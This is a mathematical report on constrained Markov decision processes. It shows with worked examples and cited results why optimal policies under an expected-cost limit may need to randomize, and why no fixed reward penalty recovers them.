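# Randomized optimal policies in constrained decision problems, and why a fixed reward penalty does not recover them

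## Constrained decision problems and penalized rewards

In a constrained decision problem, an agent must collect as much reward as it can over time while keeping some cost under a limit on average. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, give the example of a wireless network controller that maximizes its users' bitrate within an energy budget. Csaba Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, mentions a government that wants to slow an epidemic while keeping the economy productive. Engineers usually formulate such a problem in one of two ways. They either state the limit and search for the best behaviour that respects it, or subtract a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward and give the resulting single reward to an ordinary solver. These two formulations are not generally equivalent.

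### The model

Both versions start from the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice that dates from the 1950s. At each step $t = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ the agent observes a state $s$, picks an action $a$, collects a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$, which depends only on the current state and action. The classical theory, which Kallenberg surveys in *Finite State and Action MDPs*, covers MDPs with finitely many states and actions, and that case is enough to show all the issues discussed here.

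In a small invented example, a machine is either cool or hot. When it is cool, it can run fast, which earns a reward of 3 and leaves it hot at the next step, or run slow, which earns 1 and keeps it cool. When it is hot, it can only rest, which earns nothing and cools it down. The cost $c(s,a)$ is the fuel burned, which is one unit for running fast and zero for the other actions.

A policy is a rule for picking actions. A deterministic policy assigns exactly one action to each state, so the machine has only two, "always run fast when cool" and "always run slow when cool". A randomized policy assigns each state a probability distribution over actions, such as "when cool, toss a coin between fast and slow". A policy is stationary if it depends only on the current state. Other policies also depend on the time or the whole history, as "run fast once, then slow for ever" does. Feinberg and Shwartz,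 in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a handbook on MDPs, warn that authors use these terms differently, and in particular disagree on whether "stationary" rules out randomizing. In this report, a stationary policy may be randomized.

To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole stream of rewards. The discounted criterion weights the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 (and below 1):

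$$V_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The long-run average criterion weights all steps equally and divides by their number:

$$V_r(\pi) = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

For a stationary policy in a finite MDP, this limit always exists. For policies with memory, the running average may keep oscillating, and Feinberg and Shwartz cover those policies by taking the lower limit instead. Replacing $r$ with $c$ in either formula gives the expected cost $V_c(\pi)$. With $\gamma = 1/2$ and a cool start, the machine that always runs fast earns $3 + 0 + 3/4 + 0 + \dots = 4$ and burns $4/3$ units of discounted fuel. If it always runs slow, it earns $2$ and burns no fuel. The long-run average rewards are $1.5$ for always running fast and $1$ for always running slow.

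A constrained MDP adds a cost limit $d$ to all this:

$$\max_\pi\; V_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c(\pi) \le d.$$

The maximum runs over every policy, including randomized and history-dependent ones. A policy is feasible if it meets the limit. Since $V_c$ is an expectation, the limit applies to the average over many runs, and a single run of a feasible policy may have a cost above $d$. The start state, or the distribution $\mu$ it is drawn from, is part of the problem, because the same policy can meet the limit from one start state and exceed it from another. If there are several costs, each has its own limit. Many papers, including that of Lu and colleagues, instead require a second reward to reach a threshold. This is equivalent to using the negative of that reward as the cost and the negative of the threshold as $d$.

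### The Lagrangian and the penalized reward

The standard device for moving a constraint into the objective is the Lagrangian,

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(V_c(\pi) - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

A policy's penalized reward falls by the multiplier $\lambda$ for each unit of cost above the limit and rises by $\lambda$ for each unit below it.

Suppose an adversary could choose $\lambda \ge 0$ to minimize $L(\pi,\lambda)$ after seeing the policy $\pi$. If the policy is feasible, the adversary can do no better than $\lambda = 0$, which gives $L = V_r(\pi)$. If it is infeasible, the adversary can drive $L$ to minus infinity by raising $\lambda$ without bound. The constrained problem is therefore the same as maximizing $\min_{\lambda \ge 0} L(\pi,\lambda)$ over $\pi$, where $\lambda$ is chosen separately for each policy. Szepesvári shows this with the opposite signs.

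Now hold $\lambda$ fixed. Expectations add, so under the discounted criterion

$$V_r(\pi) - \lambda V_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \bigl(r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda c(s_t,a_t)\bigr)\right] = V_{r-\lambda c}(\pi),$$

and the Lagrangian becomes

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V_{r-\lambda c}(\pi) + \lambda d.$$

The last term is the same for every policy, so the policies that maximize $L(\cdot,\lambda)$ are exactly those that maximize the expected total of the single reward $r - \lambda c$. The same algebra holds for the long-run average. The problem is now an ordinary unconstrained MDP with a fixed penalty on cost. With $\lambda = 1$, for instance, running the machine fast is worth $3 - 1 = 2$ and running it slow is still worth 1. The cost limit $d$ can affect which policy is chosen only if it is used to set $\lambda$.

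Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe this penalized version as the customary approach and say it is appealing because it is a plain MDP that standard reinforcement learning algorithms can solve. (Reinforcement learning methods find good policies by trial and error, without a known model of the transitions.) An engineer with a working solver only has to edit the reward function. The solver does not have to handle constraints, and its usual guarantees apply to the new reward.

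The drawback is that $\lambda$ has to be chosen, which Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe as a slow manual calibration that must be repeated for each problem. A value of $\lambda$ that brings the penalized problem close to the constrained one depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner usually does not know. On this account, a fixed penalty would work if an engineer spent enough time tuning it. Whether that is right depends on the kind of policy an ordinary solver returns.

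### Why an unconstrained MDP has a deterministic optimum

Every finite MDP without constraints has a deterministic optimal policy, because an average of several numbers cannot exceed the largest of them.

Write $v^*(s)$ for the most discounted reward that any policy can expect from state $s$, and write

$$q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v^*(s')$$

for the value of taking action $a$ now and behaving as well as possible afterwards. A policy that randomizes in state $s$ gets, for this one step, the weighted average $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, q(s,a)$, which is at most $\max_a q(s,a)$. In the machine with $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 1/2$, the optimal values are $v^*(\text{cool}) = 8/3$ and $v^*(\text{hot}) = 4/3$. Running fast when cool is worth $2 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac43 = 8/3$, running slow is worth $1 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac83 = 7/3$, and tossing a coin between them is worth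 $5/2$. The coin only dilutes the better action.

The lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* extend this one-step argument to the whole future. The optimal values satisfy the Bellman equation $v^*(s) = \max_a q(s,a)$, so a policy can assign to each state one action that attains the maximum. If an agent starts in $s$, follows this policy for one step, and then receives a final reward of $v^*$ at the state it reaches, its expected total is exactly $v^*(s)$. Delaying this final reward by another step leaves the expected total unchanged, because the next action also attains the maximum. After $k$ steps the final reward has a weight of $\gamma^k$, which tends to zero, so the expected discounted sum of the rewards collected along the way must be $v^*(s)$. This deterministic policy is therefore optimal.

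Without a constraint, randomizing between actions that tie for best neither helps nor hurts. It is a textbook result that a deterministic optimal policy exists under both the discounted and long-run average criteria. In the discounted case, a single deterministic policy is optimal from every start state. A solver that computes $v^*$ and then picks one maximizing action per state returns a deterministic policy for any reward, including $r - \lambda c$.

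### The occupancy measure

A policy is an awkward object to optimize over when two totals matter at once. Let the machine run fast with probability $p$ whenever it is cool. Its discounted reward, multiplied by $1-\gamma$ to put it on a per-step scale, is then $(1+2p)/(1+p/2)$, which is a curve in $p$ because running fast more often also means being cool less often. In a larger MDP the dependence is far messier. It becomes simple if one describes a policy by how much time it spends on each state-action pair. The occupancy measure records this:

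$$\nu^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \Pr{}_\pi(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the entries sum to one, so each entry is a discounted share of time. Some authors, including Lu and colleagues, omit the factor, so their entries sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$. For the long-run average, $\nu^\pi(s,a)$ is the limit, as $T\to\infty$, of the same probabilities averaged over the first $T$ steps.

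Summing reward by time step gives the same total as summing it by state-action pair, hence

$$(1-\gamma)\,V_r(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \nu^\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a), \qquad (1-\gamma)\,V_c(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \nu^\pi(s,a)\, c(s,a).$$

Under the average criterion, the factor $1-\gamma$ disappears from the left-hand sides. Reward and cost are both linear in $\nu$. For the coin-tossing machine ($p = 1/2$, $\gamma = 1/2$, cool start), the shares are $0.4$ for running fast, $0.4$ for running slow and $0.2$ for resting. The per-step reward is $0.4 \cdot 3 + 0.4 \cdot 1 = 1.6$ and the per-step cost is $0.4$. Dividing by $1-\gamma$ gives a total reward of $3.2$ and total cost of $0.8$.

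It is also possible to go back from shares to a policy. Let $\nu(s) = \sum_a \nu(s,a)$ be the share of time in state $s$. The stationary policy that belongs to $\nu$ is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\nu(s,a)}{\nu(s)}$$

wherever $\nu(s) > 0$. In states with $\nu(s) = 0$, which the agent never visits, any choice will do. The formula is just the fraction of the time in $s$ that goes to action $a$.

The formula works even if $\nu$ came from a policy with memory. For example, one such policy runs the machine fast once and slow ever after. The first step has weight $1/2$, the rest step that follows has weight $1/4$, and all the slow steps together have the remaining $1/4$. The cool state therefore has a share of $3/4$, and running fast in it has a share of $1/2$, so the formula gives a stationary policy that runs fast with probability $(1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3$ at every cool step. Computing the stationary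 policy's shares directly gives $1/2$, $1/4$ and $1/4$ again, so the two policies have the same expected reward and the same expected cost.

The general proof, which Szepesvári gives in full, rests on a balance of flows. The time spent in a state comes either from starting there or from arriving there:

$$\nu(s') = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} \nu(s,a)\, P(s' \mid s,a).$$

Substituting $\nu(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s)\,\nu(s)$ gives a system of linear equations in the state shares alone. The state shares of the stationary policy $\pi$ satisfy the same system, which has only one solution for $\gamma < 1$, so the two policies have the same state shares. Multiplying by $\pi(a \mid s)$ shows that their state-action shares are also equal. The stationary policy depends on the start distribution $\mu$, and the two policies may have different shares under another start distribution.

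The formula can fail for the long-run average. For example, suppose an agent in room A can stay or leave for room B, from which it cannot return. If it tosses a fair coin once at the start to decide whether to stay forever or leave at once, its expected long-run share of time is one half in each room. Leaving happens only once and takes up no long-run share of time, so the formula yields "always stay in A", under which the agent spends all its time in A. This cannot happen when every stationary policy has a single recurrent class, meaning one set of states that the agent eventually enters and then keeps revisiting, wherever it starts.

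In the discounted case, then, nothing is lost by restricting the search to stationary policies, with or without a cost limit. The constrained problem turns into a linear program, that is, the maximization of a linear function under linear constraints:

$$\max_{\nu \ge 0}\; \sum_{s,a} \nu(s,a)\, r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} \nu(s,a)\, c(s,a) \le (1-\gamma)\,d$$

together with the flow equation for every state. A solver for linear programs finds the best shares, and the formula above converts them into a policy. Nothing in the program forces that policy to be deterministic.

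In a constrained MDP, the best policy under a cost limit may have to randomize, meaning that every deterministic policy within the limit earns strictly less reward. In that case, for any fixed penalty $\lambda$, an ordinary solver that maximizes $r - \lambda c$ and returns a deterministic policy will either exceed the limit or earn less than the best randomized policy.

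## Why the best policy under an expected-cost limit may have to randomize

Suppose a courier robot makes one delivery per episode and has two routes. The fast route earns a reward of 10 and costs 4, and the slow route earns 4 and costs nothing. The expected cost per episode may be at most 1. If the robot takes the fast route with probability $p$, its expected reward and cost are

$$V_r = 10p + 4(1-p) = 4 + 6p, \qquad V_c = 4p.$$

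The limit requires $4p \le 1$. Since the reward rises with $p$, the best choice is $p = 1/4$, which earns 5.5. The robot has only two deterministic policies. Always taking the fast route has a cost of 4, which breaks the limit, so the only feasible one is always taking the slow route, which earns 4.

A randomized policy's expected reward is an average of the deterministic policies' rewards, so it cannot exceed 10, the larger of the two. But the policy that earns 10 has an expected cost of 4, which is over the limit of 1. The only other deterministic policy, always taking the slow route, has a cost of 0 and earns 4. Randomizing between the two can give any expected cost from 0 to 4, and each unit of expected cost adds $6/4 = 1.5$ units of expected reward. In a plot of expected reward against expected cost, the deterministic policies are the points $(0, 4)$ and $(4, 10)$, the randomized policies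 fill the segment between them, and the best point within the limit is $(1, 5.5)$. If the limit were exactly 0, or 4 or more, the best feasible point would be an end of the segment and the robot would have no reason to randomize.

The robot never actually pays 1. It pays 4 in a quarter of its episodes and nothing in the rest.

### The optimum can depend on the starting distribution

The courier always starts in the same state. When an agent may start in several, the optimal policy can also depend on how likely each of them is. Szepesvári shows this in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* with two states, left and right. On the left, the agent can stay, for a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, or move right, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. On the right it can only stay, for a reward of 1 and a cost of $-1$, which is a credit. The limit is $d = 0$, and $\gamma = 0$, so only the first step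 counts. (Szepesvári writes the cost as a second reward with the opposite sign.)

Let $\beta$ be the chance of starting on the left and $p$ the probability of staying there. Then

$$V_r = \beta(1-p) + (1-\beta), \qquad V_c = \beta(1-p) - (1-\beta).$$

The limit $V_c \le 0$ requires $p \ge (2\beta-1)/\beta$. The reward falls as $p$ rises, so for $\beta \ge 1/2$ the best policy stays left with probability $(2\beta-1)/\beta$ and earns $2(1-\beta)$. For smaller $\beta$, always moving right is feasible and optimal.

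| Chance of starting left | Best probability of staying left | Expected reward | Best deterministic reward within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, point out that for $\beta$ strictly between 1/2 and 1 the optimal stationary policy is unique and randomized. They also work through the case $\gamma = 1/4$, where later steps also count. Moving right then has an immediate cost of 1 and earns later credits worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma) = 1/3$, for a net cost of $2/3$. With $\beta = 7/9$, the unique optimum is to toss a fair coin at every step on the left to decide whether to move. Their formulas also imply that for $\gamma \ge 1/2$ the later credits offset the whole cost of moving, so the limit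 has no effect and the agent should always move.

In an unconstrained MDP, the agent never needs to know the starting distribution. If $v^\pi(s)$ is the expected reward from start state $s$, the expected reward under a distribution $\mu$ is $\sum_s \mu(s)\, v^\pi(s)$. A single deterministic policy maximizes every $v^\pi(s)$ at once, so it maximizes this sum whatever the weights. A cost limit applies to the weighted sum of expected costs, so a lower cost from one start state allows a higher cost from another. How much higher depends on the weights. At $\beta = 0.8$, the runs that start on the right leave room for 0.2 of expected cost. The runs that start on the left make up 0.8 of the total, so the agent can move in a quarter of them.

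Treating each start state as a problem of its own gives a worse answer here. If the agent is certain to start on the left, it can only stay, since any chance of moving breaks the limit. If it is certain to start on the right, it has no choice to make. "Always stay left" is therefore optimal from each state separately, yet at $\beta = 0.8$ it earns only half of the optimum. (A note to Szepesvári's post names "always move right" as the policy that is optimal from each state, but that policy exceeds the limit from the left.)

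This conflicts with Bellman's principle of optimality, the basis of dynamic programming, which requires that whatever state an optimal policy has reached, the rest of the policy be optimal for the problem that starts there. A planner who noticed that a run had begun on the left and solved the problem again from that state, with the same limit, would never move right. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) reports that a constrained multichain MDP, in which some policies have several separate recurrent classes, may have a unique optimal policy that violates the principle. The conflict disappears when the limit must hold along each run, not just on average over runs.

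### How much randomization the limits require

Both examples need only one coin. The linear program over occupancy measures shows why, and gives a bound for any number of limits. The program has one flow equation for each of the $|S|$ states. With costs $c_1, \dots, c_n$ and limits $d_1, \dots, d_n$, one can write its remaining constraints as

$$\sum_{s,a} \nu(s,a)\, c_i(s,a) + w_i = (1-\gamma)\, d_i, \quad w_i \ge 0, \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, n.$$

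The variable $w_i$ is the part of limit $i$ that the policy does not use, and including it turns that limit from an inequality into an equation. There are then $|S| + n$ equations in all.

The feasible solutions form a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon, and a linear objective always reaches its maximum at some corner. A corner cannot have more positive variables than the program has equations. If a solution had more, changing only its positive variables would give more unknowns than equations, so there would be a direction in which they could move while still satisfying every equation. A small enough step either way along this direction would keep them all positive, so the solution would lie midway between two other feasible solutions and could not be a corner.

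An optimal corner therefore has at most $|S| + n$ positive entries $\nu(s,a)$. Each state the agent visits needs at least one of them, which leaves at most $n$ for additional actions. Unvisited states do not loosen this bound, because their equations contain no positive variables and drop out of the count. If the policy does not exhaust limit $i$, then $w_i > 0$ also counts toward the $|S| + n$ positive variables, so only exhausted limits can force the agent to randomize.

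In the two-state example at $\beta = 0.8$, the program has three variables for actions, and its solution assigns 0.6 to staying left, 0.2 to moving and 0.2 to being on the right. With two states and one limit, the bound allows at most three positive entries, and this solution has three. The left state's share is $0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8$, so the agent stays there with probability $0.6/0.8 = 0.75$, as before.

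Szepesvári credits this bound to the third chapter of Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. The bound implies that some optimal policy randomizes in at most $n$ states, but the $n$ additional actions may all be in one state. Suppose the robot has a second fast route, which also earns 10 but incurs 4 units of a different cost, and that each cost has a limit of 1. The robot should take each fast route with probability $1/4$ and the slow route with probability $1/2$, which earns 7. If it used only two of the three routes, it could earn no more than 5.5 within the limits.

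With infinitely many states, the count $|S| + n$ is infinite and so gives no bound, and the linear program has infinitely many variables. In *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations*, Altman sets up such a program for countable state and action spaces and introduces finite approximations to it. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996) prove in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* that with countably many states and $n$ limits, some optimal stationary policy still uses at most $n$ more actions than a deterministic one. They assume that a feasible policy exists, the action sets are compact, and the transition probabilities and rewards meet continuity conditions.

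A stationary policy with even one additional action may randomize many times, because it does so again at every visit to the state. Feinberg and Shwartz prove that there is also an optimal policy that stops randomizing at some step and is deterministic and stationary from then on. Before that step, its choices may depend on the time. Here too, at most $n$ additional actions come from randomizing, and at most $n$ from the dependence on time.

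The machine that runs fast or slow is an example. With $\gamma = 1/2$, a cool start and a fuel limit of 0.8, it can earn at most 3.2 on average, which it achieves by tossing a fair coin at every cool step to choose its speed. It can also earn 3.2 by tossing a single biased coin at the start, running fast on the first step with probability 0.8 and slow at every later cool step. Starting fast earns 3.5 and burns one unit of fuel, while starting slow earns 2 and burns none, so the average earnings are $0.8 \cdot 3.5 + 0.2 \cdot 2 = 3.2$ and the average fuel use is 0.8.

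### One limit on a long-run average

The best-known early result of this kind for long-run averages is in Beutler and Ross (1985), *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*. Their intended applications were communication networks and computer systems, which process so many jobs so quickly that discounting hardly matters. They found little earlier work on constrained average-reward problems, and cited Derman's 1970 book on finite MDPs, articles by Frid (1972) and Robin (1982), and Kallenberg's 1983 monograph on linear programming.

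Beutler and Ross allow finitely many states and possibly infinitely many actions, with one reward and one cost. Their main assumption, accessibility, is that the agent can reach one particular state from every other state, whichever deterministic policy it follows. This rules out cases such as the two rooms, where an early decision determines the long-run average. It also means that every stationary policy has a single recurrent class and the same averages from every start state.

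The limit matters when every policy that is optimal without it exceeds it. If at least one deterministic policy also has a cost strictly below the limit, Theorem 4.4 guarantees an optimal policy that is either deterministic or a mix of two deterministic policies. In a mix, the agent tosses a coin with a fixed bias at each step to choose which of the two to follow. No policy within the limit does better, even if it has memory.

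The proof uses the penalized reward $r - \lambda c$. For each $\lambda$, some deterministic policy maximizes the long-run average of this reward, and the cost of that policy never rises as $\lambda$ grows. The cost starts above $d$ and eventually drops to $d$ or below, because a large enough $\lambda$ makes any policy above the limit worse than the one known to lie strictly below it. If the cost equals $d$ for some $\lambda$, the corresponding deterministic policy is optimal. Otherwise the cost jumps across $d$ at a critical value $\lambda^*$. Beutler and Ross approach $\lambda^*$ from each side to obtain two deterministic policies that both maximize the penalized reward at $\lambda^*$, one with a cost above $d$ and one with a cost below.

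Both policies pick maximizing actions in the same equation,

$$J + h(s) = \max_a \left[ r(s,a) - \lambda^* c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, h(s') \right],$$

where $J$ is the best penalized average and $h(s)$ measures how much of a head start state $s$ gives. A coin toss between two maximizing actions also attains the maximum, so every mix of the two policies has the same penalized average $J$. As the coin's bias varies from one extreme to the other, the cost moves continuously from below $d$ to above it, and for some bias it equals $d$. Call the resulting policy $f$. For any other policy $u$ within the limit,

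$$V_r(f) - \lambda^* d \;\ge\; V_r(u) - \lambda^* V_c(u) \;\ge\; V_r(u) - \lambda^* d,$$

and hence $V_r(f) \ge V_r(u)$.

The proof shows only that a suitable bias exists, and one cannot in general find it by interpolating between the two costs. Beutler and Ross warn in a footnote that it is "tempting-but erroneous" to treat the long-run shares of time as linear in the bias. If the machine runs fast with probability $p$ at each cool step, it burns $p/(1+p)$ units of fuel per step in the long run. This is $0.5$ if it always runs fast and $0$ if it always runs slow, so interpolating for a limit of $0.25$ gives a fair coin, which burns $1/3$ and exceeds the limit. The right probability is $1/3$, which burns $0.25$ and earns $1.25$. Interpolation fails because the mixed machine spends more time cool than one that always runs fast, so it gets more chances to run fast.

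According to the same footnote, a mix of two policies with the same penalized average $J$ can do worse than either one, unless both choose maximizing actions everywhere. This is possible because a deterministic policy may prescribe a bad action in a state that it leaves and never revisits, which doesn't lower its long-run average. If the other policy keeps visiting that state, the mix will too, and will sometimes take the bad action there.

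In a note added in proof, Beutler and Ross report a sharper version of the theorem: an optimal policy needs to randomize between two actions in at most one state. We can see why by changing one of the two deterministic policies into the other, one state at a time. Each intermediate policy still picks maximizing actions everywhere, so it is still optimal for the penalized reward. The costs along this chain start above $d$ and end below it, so either some policy has a cost of exactly $d$, or two consecutive policies have costs on opposite sides of $d$. In the second case, the two policies differ in only one state, and randomizing between their actions there is enough to reach a cost of exactly $d$. The result agrees with the linear program's bound for $n = 1$.

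Beutler and Ross also cover the remaining cases. If some policy that is optimal without the limit respects it, that policy is also optimal with the limit. If no deterministic policy respects the limit, no policy does. They left one case partly open, in which the smallest cost that any deterministic policy can achieve is exactly $d$. The critical $\lambda$ may then be infinite, and their method gives no answer. This cannot happen with finitely many actions, because there are then finitely many deterministic policies, and beyond some finite $\lambda$ the maximizing policy has the smallest possible cost.

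*Ergodic control of Markov chains with constraints* (1994) proves under very general conditions that, with a countable state space and $m$ limits on long-run averages, an optimal stationary policy needs at most $m$ randomizations.

### How much an agent loses without randomization

Randomizing can add a lot of reward, even though the policy needs at most one coin per limit. For any limit $d$ between 0 and 4, the courier earns $4 + 1.5d$ if it may randomize. If it may not, it earns 4 until $d$ reaches 4, where its reward jumps to 10. At $d = 3.9$, the two rewards are 9.85 and 4, so a ban on randomizing loses almost the whole difference in reward between the courier's best and worst policies.

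Szepesvári notes that the loss can be just as large in the two-state example. If $\beta$ is slightly above $1/2$, the optimal policy nearly always moves right and earns nearly 1. The only deterministic policy within the limit always stays left and earns just under $1/2$, which makes it the worst of all policies. Across problems, the loss has no upper bound. If the courier's fast route earned $R$ instead of 10, with the limit back at 1, the randomized policy would earn $3 + R/4$, while the best deterministic policy would still earn 4.

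With a single limit, if any policy is feasible, some deterministic policy is too, because a deterministic policy always attains the lowest possible expected cost. This can fail with two limits. Suppose the courier's employer also requires an expected reward of at least 5. The slow route alone gives too little reward, and the fast route alone exceeds the cost limit, but taking the fast route with any probability between $1/6$ and $1/4$ satisfies both limits.

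Deciding whether a deterministic policy can meet the limits may also be very hard. Szepesvári proves that this problem is NP-hard in general, so a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for a large class of problems that have no known ones. The proof starts from a classic problem in this class, which asks whether a network of one-way roads between $N$ towns contains a round trip that visits each town exactly once. Let the towns be states and the roads actions, and let the agent collect one unit whenever it leaves the home town. A deterministic policy either never returns home or returns every $m$ steps, for some $m \le N$, without visiting any town twice in between. If it returns, its discounted total is $1/(1-\gamma^m)$. An upper and a lower limit can together force this total to equal $1/(1-\gamma^N)$, so that a deterministic policy meets both limits exactly when it traces a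 round trip through all $N$ towns. If the agent may randomize, the problem becomes whether a system of linear equations and inequalities has a solution, which standard algorithms can decide in polynomial time.

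## Why no fixed penalty returns the randomized policy

Put a fixed penalty λ on the courier's cost and drop the limit. The fast route is then worth $10 - 4\lambda$ and the slow route is still worth 4, so taking the fast route with probability $p$ has a penalized reward of

$$p\,(10 - 4\lambda) + 4(1-p) = 4 + (6 - 4\lambda)\,p.$$

For $\lambda < 1.5$, the penalized reward rises with $p$, so the solver returns "always fast", whose cost of 4 exceeds the limit of 1. For $\lambda > 1.5$, it falls with $p$, so the solver returns "always slow", which stays within the limit but has a reward of 4 instead of the optimal 5.5. At exactly $\lambda = 1.5$, every $p$ gives a penalized reward of 4, so the optimal policy, $p = 1/4$, ties with every other policy.

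More careful tuning doesn't help. At $\lambda = 1.499$ the solver still returns "always fast", and at $1.501$ it returns "always slow". A method that adjusts $p$ in small steps along the gradient does no better, because at $\lambda = 1.5$ the gradient is zero and $p$ stays wherever it started. (Adding an entropy bonus would break the tie, but the objective would then no longer be a fixed price on cost.)

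The penalized reward also lacks information that the optimal policy depends on. For any limit $d$ between 0 and 4, the critical penalty is 1.5, so the critical reward $r - 1.5c$ stays the same, but the best $p$ changes with $d$, as $d/4$. A procedure given only this reward cannot determine whether to take the fast route a quarter or half of the time. In the two-state example with $\gamma = 0$, the missing information is the starting distribution. Moving right has a penalized reward of $1 - \lambda$ and staying left has 0, so the critical penalty is 1 for any probability $\beta$ of starting on the left. But the optimal probability of staying left rises from 0 to 1 as $\beta$ goes from 1/2 to 1.

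### The general argument

In a discounted problem with one cost limit $d$, if every policy that is optimal without the limit exceeds it, then a constrained-optimal policy $\pi^*$ must have a cost of exactly $d$. If its cost were lower, the agent could follow an unconstrained optimum in a small enough fraction of episodes and $\pi^*$ in the rest, which would earn more reward and still respect the limit.

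Write $V^*$ for the reward of $\pi^*$. Since $V_c(\pi^*) = d$, the penalty term in the Lagrangian vanishes, and

$$L(\pi^*, \lambda) = V^* \quad \text{for every } \lambda \ge 0.$$

Let the dual function $D(\lambda) = \max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda)$ be the best Lagrangian value at a given λ. It is never below $V^*$, because $\pi^*$ is one of the policies in the maximum. So $\pi^*$ maximizes the Lagrangian only if $D(\lambda) = V^*$, the lowest value $D$ can take. Such a λ is called an optimal multiplier, written $\lambda^*$. At any other λ, some policy has a strictly higher penalized reward than $\pi^*$, so even a solver that can return randomized policies will not return $\pi^*$.

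At $\lambda^*$, the reward $r - \lambda^* c$ defines an ordinary MDP, which has a deterministic optimal policy $g$. This policy ties with $\pi^*$, so $V_r(g) - \lambda^*(V_c(g) - d) = V^*$, or

$$V_r(g) - V^* = \lambda^*\,\bigl(V_c(g) - d\bigr).$$

Here $\lambda^*$ is positive, since otherwise $\pi^*$ would be optimal without the limit. If the cost of $g$ is above $d$, its reward is therefore higher than $V^*$, but it breaks the limit. If its cost is below $d$, its reward falls short of $V^*$ by $\lambda^*$ for every unit of cost left unused. For the courier's slow route, the shortfall is $1.5 \cdot 1 = 1.5$. If its cost is exactly $d$, $g$ is a constrained optimum, which cannot happen when the optimum has to randomize.

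When randomization is necessary, only one multiplier is optimal. Suppose instead that $D$ equaled $V^*$ on a whole interval, and let $g$ be a deterministic maximizer at some λ inside it. The function $L(g,\cdot)$ is a straight line with slope $d - V_c(g)$ that touches the flat stretch of $D$ from below at an interior point, so its slope must be zero. Then $V_c(g) = d$, and $g$ would be optimal without randomization. An engineer tuning a penalty is therefore looking for a single number, and at that number more than one policy maximizes the penalized reward.

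### How the cost jumps across the limit

As the penalty rises, the solver's policy moves from one side of the limit to the other, and a monotonicity lemma from Beutler and Ross describes how. Let $\pi$ maximize the penalized reward at λ and $\pi'$ at a larger value $\lambda'$. Each policy is at least as good as the other at its own penalty:

$$V_r(\pi) - \lambda V_c(\pi) \ge V_r(\pi') - \lambda V_c(\pi'),$$
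$$V_r(\pi') - \lambda' V_c(\pi') \ge V_r(\pi) - \lambda' V_c(\pi).$$

Adding the two lines cancels the rewards and leaves $(\lambda' - \lambda)\,(V_c(\pi) - V_c(\pi')) \ge 0$, so a higher penalty never leads to a higher cost. Substituting this into the upper line gives $V_r(\pi) \ge V_r(\pi')$, so a higher penalty never leads to a higher reward. Both results hold however the solver breaks ties.

A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so the cost of the solver's policy decreases in steps as λ rises. Luo and Pappas (2024), in *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints*, prove this for a scheduling problem. In each time slot, their agent chooses which of several sources, if any, to sample and transmit over an unreliable channel. It tries to limit the damage from outdated estimates while transmitting in no more than a given share of slots. As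 the penalty per transmission rises, the share of slots that the best deterministic schedule uses stays constant between sudden drops. When the allowed share lies between two of these constant levels, Luo and Pappas mix the schedules on either side of the drop, as Beutler and Ross do.

Luo and Pappas describe bisection on the penalty λ as a common method in their field. It searches for a λ at which the cost equals the limit, but they point out that such a λ need not exist because the cost jumps between the steps of the staircase. For the courier, suppose the search starts with the interval from 0 to 5. The midpoint 2.5 gives "always slow", so the search continues between 0 and 2.5. The next midpoint, 1.25, gives "always fast", and the two after it, 1.875 and 1.5625, both give "always slow". After ten halvings the interval is about 0.005 wide, and the costs at its two ends are still 4 and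 0.

### Corners and edges

Plotting each policy's expected cost and reward shows which policies a fixed penalty can find. With no cost limit, each corner of the linear program's set of occupancy measures has at most $|S|$ positive entries, which is one action per visited state, so each corner comes from a deterministic policy. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*, prove a version of this for much more general state and action spaces, where every extreme point with finite total mass comes from a deterministic stationary policy.

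Expected cost and reward are linear in the occupancy measure, so the set of achievable pairs $(V_c, V_r)$ is a linear projection of a polytope. This set is a polygon, or a line segment as for the courier, and each corner or endpoint comes from at least one deterministic policy. The same holds for long-run averages when every stationary policy has a single recurrent class.

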